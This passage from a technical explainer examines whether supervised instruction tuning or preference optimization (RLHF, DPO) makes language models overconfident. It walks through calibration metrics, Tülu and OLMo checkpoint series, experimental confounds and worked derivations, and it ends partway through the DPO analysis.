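# How supervised instruction tuning and preference optimization each affect the calibration of language models

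## Calibration and the stages of training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are correct. Base models, which developers train only to predict the next token in a large text corpus, are often close to calibrated on multiple-choice questions. The chat models that developers make from them are usually less well calibrated, mostly because they are overconfident.

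Developers turn a base model into a chat model in stages. Supervised instruction tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on example instructions and responses. Preference optimization then trains the model on judgments of which response is better, using either reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or a shorter method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Researchers disagree about whether SFT, preference optimization, or both damage the model's calibration on unseen tasks, meaning tasks whose questions and format were not in the data for the stage being studied. Developers who want confidence scores that users can rely on need to know which stage to change.

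### Confidence in an answer letter

The usual formal definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the answer a model picks, $Y$ the correct answer and $\hat{P}$ the model's confidence in its pick. Calibration is perfect when

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

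Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers, and it is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always has confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, although its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

Most studies of the question use multiple-choice tests, because each answer is a single letter whose probability is easy to read off. The most common is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) assembled from freely available practice exams and similar material in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the model a prompt that named the subject, showed up to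 five solved examples and ended with "Answer:". They took whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D had the highest probability of coming next as the model's answer.

The four letters rarely receive all of the probability, since some of it goes to other tokens with which a reply might begin. Researchers therefore divide by the letters' total. In the notation of Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, the confidence in option $j$ is

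$$\hat{p}_j(x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y = j \mid x)}{\sum_{j' \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \pi_\theta(y = j' \mid x)},$$

where $x$ is the prompt with the question and its options, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y = j \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to letter $j$. Suppose the letters get 0.42, 0.14, 0.07 and 0.07. They add up to 0.70, and the renormalized confidences are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The division removes the missing 0.30 from view. A model that gave the letters a tenth as much, and would hardly ever reply with a letter at all, would end up with the same four confidences.

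This token-level confidence differs from the confidence a model states in words ("I am 80% sure"), and a model can be well calibrated in one and badly calibrated in the other. The dispute over training stages is mainly about token-level confidence.

Base models do not always do well on this measure. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters at the AI company Anthropic. The larger ones were well calibrated when the prompt listed the options with letters. Without the list, probability spreads over different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Including five solved examples in the prompt improved calibration, and replacing the last option with "none of the above" made it worse. GPT-3, the base model that Hendrycks and colleagues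 tested in 2020, did poorly even with lettered options. Without solved examples in the prompt, its average confidence in some subjects differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. The dispute therefore starts from a finding about large base models in a favourable format.

### Measuring the gap

A reliability diagram sorts answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) gives an example from questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 was right on 93% of the answers where its average confidence was 0.96, which is close to the diagonal. At a similar confidence, the older GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time.

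Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. With $n$ answers in $M$ bins, and $B_m$ for the set of answers in bin $m$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in the bin, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ their accuracy and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence. Take 100 answers, of which 60 have confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.7, while the other 40 have confidence 0.5 and accuracy 0.5. The first bin is off by 0.2 and holds 60% of the answers, the second is not off at all, and ECE is $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.12$.

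Some studies instead report the overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. Here it is $0.74 - 0.62 = 0.12$, the same as the ECE. The two measures differ when a model is overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others. If the 40 less confident answers had been right 80% of the time, the overconfidence gap would be zero and the ECE would be 0.24.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome,

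$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{p}_i - c_i)^2,$$

with $\hat{p}_i$ the confidence in answer $i$, and $c_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense prefer it to ECE on one point: a model can bring ECE to zero by attaching the overall accuracy to every answer, whereas the Brier score is lowest only when the probabilities match the true frequencies. The same 100 answers show the difference.

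| Confidence on the 60 answers and on the 40 | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 (the original model) | 0.12 | 0.250 |
| 0.62 and 0.62 (overall accuracy on every answer) | 0 | 0.236 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 (the true frequencies) | 0 | 0.226 |

ECE also depends on choices that vary from study to study. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of answers. A larger difference comes from which probabilities go into the bins. Many studies count only the top answer to each question, and others count all four options. If a model always puts 0.91 on one letter and 0.03 on each of the rest, and its top letter is right 70% of the time, its ECE by the top answer is 0.21. If the remaining correct answers fall evenly on the other three letters, each of those is right 10% of the time, and the ECE over all options is 0.105. ECE figures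 from two papers are comparable only if both count the same options.

### From base model to chat model

OpenAI set the pattern for the later stages of training with InstructGPT, a family of models described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote example responses and ranked model outputs. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 to train a model of the contractors' preferences, and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

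**SFT.** The objective is cross-entropy, the same loss as in pretraining, but developers count it only on the tokens of the response, as in the formula in *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

Here $x$ is an instruction and $y$ its example response, both from the dataset $\mathcal{D}_{\text{SFT}}$. $M$ is now the number of tokens in the response, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ is the response tokens before it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the tokens in the example responses.

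Pretraining and SFT both minimize cross-entropy loss, which, as Guo and colleagues note, is lowest in expectation only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Minimizing it on a vast corpus therefore pushes a base model toward calibration. This effect is much less reliable in SFT, because the examples are few and developers often go through them many times. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT SFT models for 16 passes over the data. The loss on held-out examples began to worsen after the first pass, but OpenAI continued because human ratings kept improving. Repeated passes can raise a model's confidence, as Guo and colleagues observed in image classifiers. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by becoming more confident.

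**PPO-style RLHF.** Developers first fit a reward model $r_\phi(x, y)$, a network with parameters $\phi$ that gives a score to response $y$ for prompt $x$. Contractors compare responses, and the reward model learns to score the preferred response $y_w$ above the rejected one $y_l$. Developers then train the language model to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\bigl[r_\phi(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr].$$

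The prompts $x$ come from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and the model under training, $\pi_\theta$, generates the responses. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses generated by $\pi_\theta$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. A larger $\beta$ penalizes this divergence more heavily, which keeps the model closer to its starting point (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm used to maximize the objective.

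No term in this objective refers to how often an answer is correct, except in so far as the contractors' preferences track correctness. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from its exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best possible model under the objective, $r$ is the reward, and $\propto$ means "proportional to", so dividing by the total over all responses makes the probabilities add up to one. Before this division, each response's old probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the SFT model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the first earns 0.2 more reward. Its probability rises to 0.65 with $\beta = 1$ and to 0.92 with $\beta = 0.1$. If the second answer earned the extra 0.2 instead, its probability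 would rise to 0.83 with $\beta = 0.1$. The objective can therefore sharpen a distribution by moving probability to the answer that already had the most, or it can make a different answer the most likely. Neither outcome follows directly for MMLU, however, because the rewards are for whole responses to other prompts, and any effect on the answer letters has to come from generalization.

**DPO.** Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution so that the reward model drops out. What remains is a loss on the preference pairs themselves:

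$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\bigl[\log(1 + e^{-\Delta})\bigr], \qquad \Delta = \beta\,\bigl(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\bigr), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is now a dataset of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and $\beta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ have the same roles as before. The shift $s(y)$ measures how far the model has raised or lowered a response's probability relative to the reference, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two shifts, multiplied by $\beta$. Training widens this margin and gives most weight to pairs that the model still has in the wrong order. If contractors split 70 to 30 over a pair and the data include every vote, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. The loss keeps falling as the margin widens if the pair appears with only a single verdict.

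Open recipes often add a third stage. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model only if a check confirms that its answer is correct, for instance in mathematics. Such training commonly uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which appears in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The version in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) samples several responses to a prompt and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Releases like Tülu 3, which includes the model after SFT, after DPO and after RLVR, let outsiders compare the stages.

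### The GPT-4 figure

The dispute goes back to one figure in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which shows two reliability diagrams for the same subset of MMLU. The pretrained model's points lie almost on the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, the model (labeled "ppo") has an ECE of 0.074, about ten times as high. The diagrams bin the model's confidence in each of the four answer options, so neither ECE is comparable to one computed only from top answers. Lost knowledge is an unlikely cause of the increase, because the base and RLHF models did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exam questions that OpenAI tried.

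OpenAI's two calibration diagrams for GPT-4 compare the model before and after all of post-training. ECE rises from 0.007 to 0.074, but OpenAI published no diagram for a model that had been through SFT alone, so the comparison can't show how much of the rise, if any, came from SFT. The label "ppo" on the second diagram names an algorithm used in post-training and doesn't establish that PPO caused the rise.

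Later papers nevertheless linked the figure to a specific stage of training. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) cites OpenAI for raising the question of whether RLHF harms calibration, and Xiao and colleagues cite the report as the first observation of a harm they attribute to preference alignment. Kadavath and colleagues had noticed poor calibration in an RLHF model a year before the report, though one adjustment to the temperature, a number that flattens or sharpens all the probabilities, largely corrected it. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early study that examined the stages separately, pointed to instruction tuning instead.

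In 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense still grouped the two stages together, writing that "instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration" and citing the GPT-4 report. They also checked developers' reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OLMo 3, and found no calibration results in any of them. Evidence that separates the stages has to come from researchers who have measured openly released models themselves.

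## How the effect of one stage can be isolated

Comparing an open base model with its developer's chat version has the same weakness as OpenAI's GPT-4 diagrams, because several training stages may separate the two. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) classifies Meta's Llama-2-chat as trained with reinforcement learning and the first Mistral-Instruct as trained without it. An official instruct model may therefore have gone through SFT alone or through several stages, and developers of newer models often don't disclose the details.

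### A comparison of official models

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič et al., 2026) repeated OpenAI's GPT-4 comparison on open models from several developers. It used four multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science), a multiple-choice version of GSM8K (school mathematics), and GPQA (448 graduate-level science questions). Each prompt contained three solved examples, and confidence was the renormalized probability of an answer letter.

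ECE was worse after instruction tuning in most model families. Many instruct models put nearly all their probability on one letter regardless of the question, which Müller and colleagues call polarization. Mistral's models were an exception. "Instruction tuning" here means everything a developer did to turn its base model into its instruct model, so the result can't be attributed to SFT.

The Mistral exception does not show that preference optimization is the cause elsewhere. The first Mistral-Instruct, from 2023, was trained without reinforcement learning, but Müller and colleagues tested Mistral models from 2024 and 2025. They note that developers have not disclosed how they trained the models in the study.

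Some pairs also combine models from different releases. The Llama 3 comparison uses the Llama 3.1 base model, from July 2024, and the Llama 3.3 instruct model, from December. One of the two Mistral pairs uses the Mistral Small 3.1 base model and the version 3.2 instruct model. In these pairs, the measured difference includes any change the developer made between versions.

The choice of prompt also makes the effect of a stage hard to isolate. Müller and colleagues tested four prompts and kept the one with the highest total probability on the answer letters, averaged across models. With this prompt, instruct models assigned the letters a total probability of 0.99, and base models assigned them 0.24. With a plainer prompt, the totals were 0.36 for instruct models and 0.59 for base models. They had to leave out the base version of Google's Gemma 3 because it assigned the letters too little probability.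 Part of a difference in ECE between models could therefore come from how well each one handles the answer format.

Models trained to reason at length before answering differed by developer. The DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models kept their probability spread over several options, while OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral concentrated it on one. Müller and colleagues consider differences in the training pipeline the most plausible explanation, but they call this a hypothesis and ask for experiments that vary SFT and RLHF separately.

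### Releases with a model after each stage

Researchers can partly separate the effects of the stages, without any new training, by using a checkpoint series, which is the set of models a developer saved after each stage of one recipe. Neighbouring checkpoints differ by a single stage. Most of the series in use come from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory that develops the Tülu and OLMo models. The Zephyr series comes from the company Hugging Face.

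| Series | Starting model | SFT data | Preference stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Mistral 7B | UltraChat | DPO on UltraFeedback | none |
| Tülu 2 | Llama 2 (7B, 13B, 70B) | 326,154 examples | DPO on UltraFeedback | none |
| Tülu 2.5 | mainly Tülu 2 13B | as for Tülu 2 | DPO or PPO, on various datasets | none |
| Tülu 3 | Llama 3.1 | about 940,000 examples | DPO on over 300,000 prompts | RLVR |
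| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 base | 939,104 prompts | DPO on about 367,000 prompts | RLVR with PPO |
| OLMo 2 13B | OLMo 2 base | 939,104 prompts | DPO on about 378,000 prompts | RLVR with PPO |

The institute also trained OLMo 2 models with 1 and 32 billion parameters, using a slightly smaller SFT mix of 866,138 prompts and running RLVR with GRPO. OLMo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, also has separate checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR. Researchers have measured the calibration of both the Zephyr and Tülu 3 series.

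The SFT mixes are broad. Ivison and colleagues assembled the Tülu 2 mix from eleven sources. The largest is ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots, with 114,046 examples. Another 100,000 examples come from FLAN, a collection of older language tasks rewritten as instructions, and half of these include worked reasoning. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe et al., 2025) classified the Tülu 3 mix and found that 36% of it was mathematics and 15% was code.

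Ivison and colleagues copied Zephyr's settings for the preference stage of Tülu 2 and made three passes over UltraFeedback, which Lambert and colleagues describe as having only about 60,000 samples. Lambert and colleagues wanted more data for Tülu 3 and built preference sets about 30% as large as their SFT mix.

Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*) made the preference data for OLMo 2 by collecting responses from a pool of 20 models and from early versions of OLMo 2 itself. GPT-4o rated each response for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. The researchers took the response with the highest average rating as the preferred one and drew the rejected one at random from the rest. The preferences in this series therefore come from a language model's ratings, whereas those for InstructGPT came from contractors who ranked outputs.

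All of these series except Tülu 2.5 use DPO alone for the preference stage. Tülu 2.5 includes PPO and DPO models trained on the same preference data. According to the *Model Card for Tulu V2.5 PPO 13B*, the Allen Institute for AI trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback and then reused the same prompts for PPO. The *Model Card for Tulu V2.5 DPO 13B* describes a DPO model that also starts from Tülu 2 and uses the same dataset. For this model, the preferred response is determined by the average of UltraFeedback's detailed scores.

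A difference in calibration between these two models can't come from the base model, the SFT data or the choice of preference dataset, but it could still come from several parts of the method, such as PPO's use of newly generated responses or errors in its reward model. The *tulu v25 suite* also includes a PPO model trained with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, so researchers can check whether the quality of the reward model matters.

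Even these series don't always start from a clean base model. OLMo 2's base model had already seen FLAN instruction data and the GSM8K training questions in the last part of pretraining. Comparing it with the SFT checkpoint therefore shows the effect of additional instruction data, some of which may already be present in the base model. A later stage can also introduce test questions that the model hadn't seen before. Ivison and colleagues found that UltraFeedback contains prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and dropped that test when comparing models trained on UltraFeedback.

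### Confidence and accuracy

Suppose a researcher runs one series through a multiple-choice test and gets the following invented results.

| Checkpoint | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 62% | 60% | 2 points |
| SFT | 75% | 64% | 11 points |
| DPO | 82% | 66% | 16 points |

The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 14 points, and the middle checkpoint shows that 9 of those points appeared during SFT and 5 during DPO. SFT raised confidence by 13 points and accuracy by 4, while DPO raised confidence by 7 and accuracy by 2. With only the first and last models, the researcher would see just the total increase and might blame DPO because it was the most recent step.

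The gap puts a floor under ECE. Mean confidence minus accuracy is the same as the weighted sum of the differences in the separate bins, and positive and negative differences cancel in that sum. ECE takes absolute values first, so nothing cancels:

$$\bigl|\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}\bigr| = \left|\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)\right| \;\le\; \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr| = \text{ECE}.$$

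ECE equals the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy when the model is overconfident in every bin or underconfident in every bin. In the example, the DPO model's ECE is at least 0.16 and the base model's is at least 0.02, but the base model's could be much higher. If the base model is overconfident by 10 points on half of its answers and underconfident by 6 on the other half, its gap is 2 points and its ECE is 0.08. If the SFT model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is 0.11. SFT then adds 9 points to the gap but only 0.03 to ECE, while DPO could still add 0.05 to ECE. A paper that reported only ECE would therefore make SFT look fairly harmless compared with DPO.

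The floor is useful only for ECE computed from top answers. If all four options go into the bins, as in OpenAI's GPT-4 diagrams, the renormalized confidences for each question add up to one and exactly one option is correct. Mean confidence and mean accuracy are therefore both 25% for every model, so the gap between them is always zero.

ECE can also fall without any change in confidence. Suppose RLVR follows DPO in the example and raises accuracy from 66% to 72%, while mean confidence stays at 82%. The gap shrinks from 16 points to 10, even though the model is no more cautious. This can happen on tests where later stages raise accuracy a lot. On GSM8K, for example, the 7B version of OLMo 2 answered 74.6% of questions correctly after SFT, 82.6% after DPO and 85.1% after RLVR. On MMLU, however, DPO changed the accuracy of the three Tülu 2 models by half a point or less, so a sizeable change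 in their overconfidence on that test would have to come from a change in confidence.

Müller and colleagues warn of an extreme case, a polarized model, whose confidence is almost constant and whose ECE therefore mostly reflects its accuracy. A model that always gives its top letter 0.97 has an ECE of 0.02 on an easy test where it is right 95% of the time, and 0.47 on a hard one where it is right half the time. For this reason, they show the distribution of confidences alongside ECE, and a comparison of stages should report confidence and accuracy separately.

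### Order

Each series applies DPO after SFT, so the measured effect of DPO is its effect on an SFT model, which may differ from its effect on a base model. One reason is that confidence can't go above 100%. In the invented example, the base model's confidence was 38 points below that limit, and SFT raised it by 13 points, about a third of the possible increase. DPO then raised it by 7 of the remaining 25 points, a little over a quarter. The two effects look more similar as shares of the possible increase than they do in points.

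Applying DPO directly to the base model would test how much the order matters. If the gap rose from 2 points to 7, DPO would add 5 points to either a base model or an SFT model, and the effects of the two stages would be additive. If the gap rose to 14, DPO would add 12 points to a base model but only 5 to an SFT model. DPO's small share of the increase in the released series would then be partly due to its being applied last.

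The control is imperfect because starting DPO from the base model normally changes its reference model too. A base model also tends not to reply to instructions, so DPO would have to teach it some of what SFT normally does. A large effect on calibration could therefore come mostly from learning to reply rather than from learning preferences.

### Extra data and training steps

The DPO checkpoint has had more training than the SFT checkpoint, on new prompts and responses, so some of the change between them might have happened under any loss function. To check this, a researcher can continue SFT from the SFT checkpoint on the preferred responses in the DPO dataset, with the same prompts and number of steps. If the gap in the example again reached 16 points, extra training on such responses would be enough to explain the increase. If it stayed near 11, the increase would have to come from how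 DPO uses the data, for example from lowering the probability of the rejected responses.

The "preferred" labels in these datasets are rough. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) compared the labels in five preference datasets with the rankings of a separate reward model. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 set, the two matched on only 70% to 80% of pairs. Further SFT on the preferred responses would therefore include many that the reward model scores below the rejected ones, and DPO would raise the probability of many of these lower-scored responses relative to the rejected ones.

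The same study shows how much the choice of data can matter. The researchers applied DPO to one Llama 3.1 8B SFT model with each of the five datasets, keeping the training settings the same. The model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose from 54.95% to 57.93% with the Tülu 3 preference data but fell to 45.05% with a dataset made up entirely of code. The accuracy of a Qwen 2.5 model given the same treatment changed little, from 59.22% to between 59.56% and 60.32%. These results measure accuracy, and calibration may not vary in the same way. Still, a single DPO run shows only the effect of that dataset on that starting model, so a claim about DPO in general would need results from several datasets.

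*Fixing It in Post* applies the same kind of control to SFT. With one Llama 3.1 8B base model and fixed settings, average accuracy on a group of common tests rose from 58.98% to 60.03% with one SFT mix and to 65.19% with another. A finding that SFT is harmless may therefore hold only for the mix tested.

### Learning rates

The learning rate largely determines how far each training step moves a model's parameters, and developers usually set it much lower for preference optimization than for SFT. For the 7B version of OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues used $2 \times 10^{-5}$ in SFT, $1 \times 10^{-6}$ in DPO and $4 \times 10^{-7}$ in RLVR, so DPO's rate was a twentieth of SFT's. For the 32B version, they used $4 \times 10^{-6}$ in SFT and $2 \times 10^{-6}$ in DPO, which is half of SFT's rate. In the 7B model, DPO might therefore appear to affect calibration less than SFT only because its learning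 rate was so much lower. The developers also chose these rates by benchmark scores, so the rates may be bad for calibration.

Whether a difference in learning rate between the stages counts as a confound depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer who wants to know which stage of an existing recipe to fix needs the effect of each stage at its usual settings. A researcher who wants to know whether the DPO loss itself causes overconfidence has to run both stages at several learning rates. Comparing runs that have moved equally far from their starting checkpoints would also help. That distance could be measured, for instance, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the starting and trained models' responses to a common set of prompts.

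### Repeated runs

Training also involves chance, mainly in the order of the examples, which a random seed controls. Walsh and colleagues list three SFT runs of the 7B model with the same data, number of passes, learning rate and loss setting. The runs' average benchmark scores were 49.59, 49.74 and 49.97. Because differences of this size are common, the Interconnects newsletter post *RLHF progress* cautions against reading much into the scores of Zephyr models trained for more or less time.

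Developers also select the checkpoints they release rather than drawing them at random from their training runs. After choosing their settings, Walsh and colleagues trained with up to four seeds, and they started RLVR for the 7B and 13B models from the highest-scoring DPO checkpoints. Calibration may vary between seeds, but a public series shows only one path through the stages, which the developer chose for reasons other than calibration.

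Confidence intervals don't remove this problem. Müller and colleagues computed theirs by resampling the results 1,000 times, which accounts for chance in the selection of questions. That source of error matters on small tests such as GPQA, where 448 questions and an accuracy near 50% give a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. But every resample uses the same checkpoint, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

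With one run of each stage, a 5-point increase in the calibration gap after DPO could be due to DPO or to the choice of seed. A better design is to train several SFT models with different seeds, run DPO from each, and compare every DPO model with the SFT model it came from. If the gap after SFT ranged from 8 to 14 points but DPO added between 4 and 6 every time, the effect of DPO would be clear despite the large differences between the SFT runs.

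## The case that preference optimization does the damage

The argument that preference optimization harms calibration starts from the training objectives. Pretraining and SFT minimize cross-entropy, whereas PPO-style RLHF maximizes a reward and DPO widens the margin between two responses. *Know When You’re Wrong* (2026) concludes from this difference that SFT yields calibrated confidence and that PPO, GRPO and DPO make models overconfident.

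A small example shows why the objective matters. Suppose a model can't tell a certain group of questions apart. Each has two possible answers, and the first is right 60% of the time. If the model gives the first answer probability $p$, its average cross-entropy is

$$-0.6 \log p - 0.4 \log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.6$. Now suppose that training instead pays a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is

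$$0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2\,p,$$

which keeps rising until $p = 1$. At that point the model always gives the first answer, with complete confidence, and is still right only 60% of the time. The reward in this example tracks correctness perfectly, so more accurate preference labels wouldn't remove the problem.

### Calibration and local loss optimality

No real model reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy, but a model can be calibrated without reaching it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment based only on its confidence would lower its cross-entropy.

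Their theorem covers open-ended answers as well as multiple-choice letters. A grouping function puts replies with the same meaning together, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The model's confidence $c$ is the total probability of its most likely group. In multiple choice, each letter is its own group, so $c$ is the probability of the most likely letter.

The adjustments multiply the probability of every reply in the top group by $e^{\tau(c)}$ and then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. Here $\tau$ can be any function of the confidence $c$ with values between −1 and 1. Suppose a model has confidence 0.7 on some questions but is right on only 60% of them. Setting $\tau(0.7) = -0.44$ is a simple adjustment that lowers its confidence to 0.6 and reduces the average cross-entropy for choosing between the top answer and the rest from 0.696 to 0.673.

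The general proof follows the same idea. For a question on which the model has confidence $c$, the adjustment changes the loss by

$$\log\bigl(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\bigr) - \tau \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{top answer is right}],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. At $\tau = 0$, the slope of this expression, averaged over all questions with confidence $c$, is $c$ minus the accuracy on those questions. If the two differ, a small adjustment in one direction lowers the loss. If they are equal, no adjustment does, because the expression is convex in $\tau$. Nakkiran and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated if and only if these adjustments can gain it little.

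The theorem doesn't explain why a trained model would have no such improvements left. To explain this, Nakkiran and colleagues adopt an assumption from earlier work that pretraining on a large corpus eliminates any flaw the model could easily learn to correct. They support this assumption with partial proofs. Overconfidence is easy to correct only if the model can predict, before it starts to write, how its probability will be spread over the possible answers. It can do this for a multiple-choice question because the answer is the next token.

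SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, so Nakkiran and colleagues expect SFT models to be calibrated too. For models trained with RLHF, DPO or RLVR, they see "no reason to expect calibration", although their theory doesn't rule it out. The prediction for SFT strictly applies only to questions like those in the training data, so it may fail on unseen tasks.

Whether supervised tuning preserves calibration also depends on when training stops. Nakkiran and colleagues explain the severe overconfidence of some image classifiers by noting that developers often continue training after the loss on held-out examples has begun to rise. OpenAI did the same in the SFT stage of InstructGPT. The likelihood argument gives no reason to expect a model trained this way to be calibrated, even though its loss function is the right one.

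### The optimum with a KL penalty

The KL penalty in PPO-style RLHF keeps the probability in the two-answer example from going all the way to 1. How far it goes follows from the solution that Rafailov and colleagues start from. Written out in full for one prompt, it is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \log\bigl(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\bigr) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting it into the objective, which is the average reward minus the KL penalty, cancels the reference probabilities and leaves

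$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\bigl[\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\bigr].$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. For two answers, it is easiest to read in terms of log-odds:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

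In the example, the two answers earn average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. If a calibrated SFT model gives the first answer a probability of 0.6, training with $\beta = 0.1$ adds 2 to the log-odds and raises that probability to 0.92. Accuracy stays at 60% because the first answer was already the more probable one, so the overconfidence gap grows from zero to 32 points.

The same calculation for other levels of accuracy shows how much depends on $\beta$.

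| Confidence and accuracy of the SFT model | Confidence at the optimum, $\beta = 1$ | Confidence at the optimum, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.992 |
| 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.999 |

With $\beta = 1$, the gap never exceeds about 8 points. A strong penalty therefore limits the overconfidence but doesn't remove it unless the two answers earn the same reward. Starting from a perfectly calibrated SFT model doesn't help, because the optimum is always more confident than that model. These figures describe the end point of training, which a short PPO run may not reach. They also depend on the assumption that the reward applies directly to the answers being tested.

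### DPO with one verdict per pair

The DPO loss leads to the same optimum only if the preference data contain enough information. Suppose a fraction $q$ of annotators prefer response $y_w$ to $y_l$ and the dataset includes every vote. The average DPO loss on this pair is

$$q \log(1 + e^{-\Delta}) + (1-q)\log(1 + e^{\Delta}),$$

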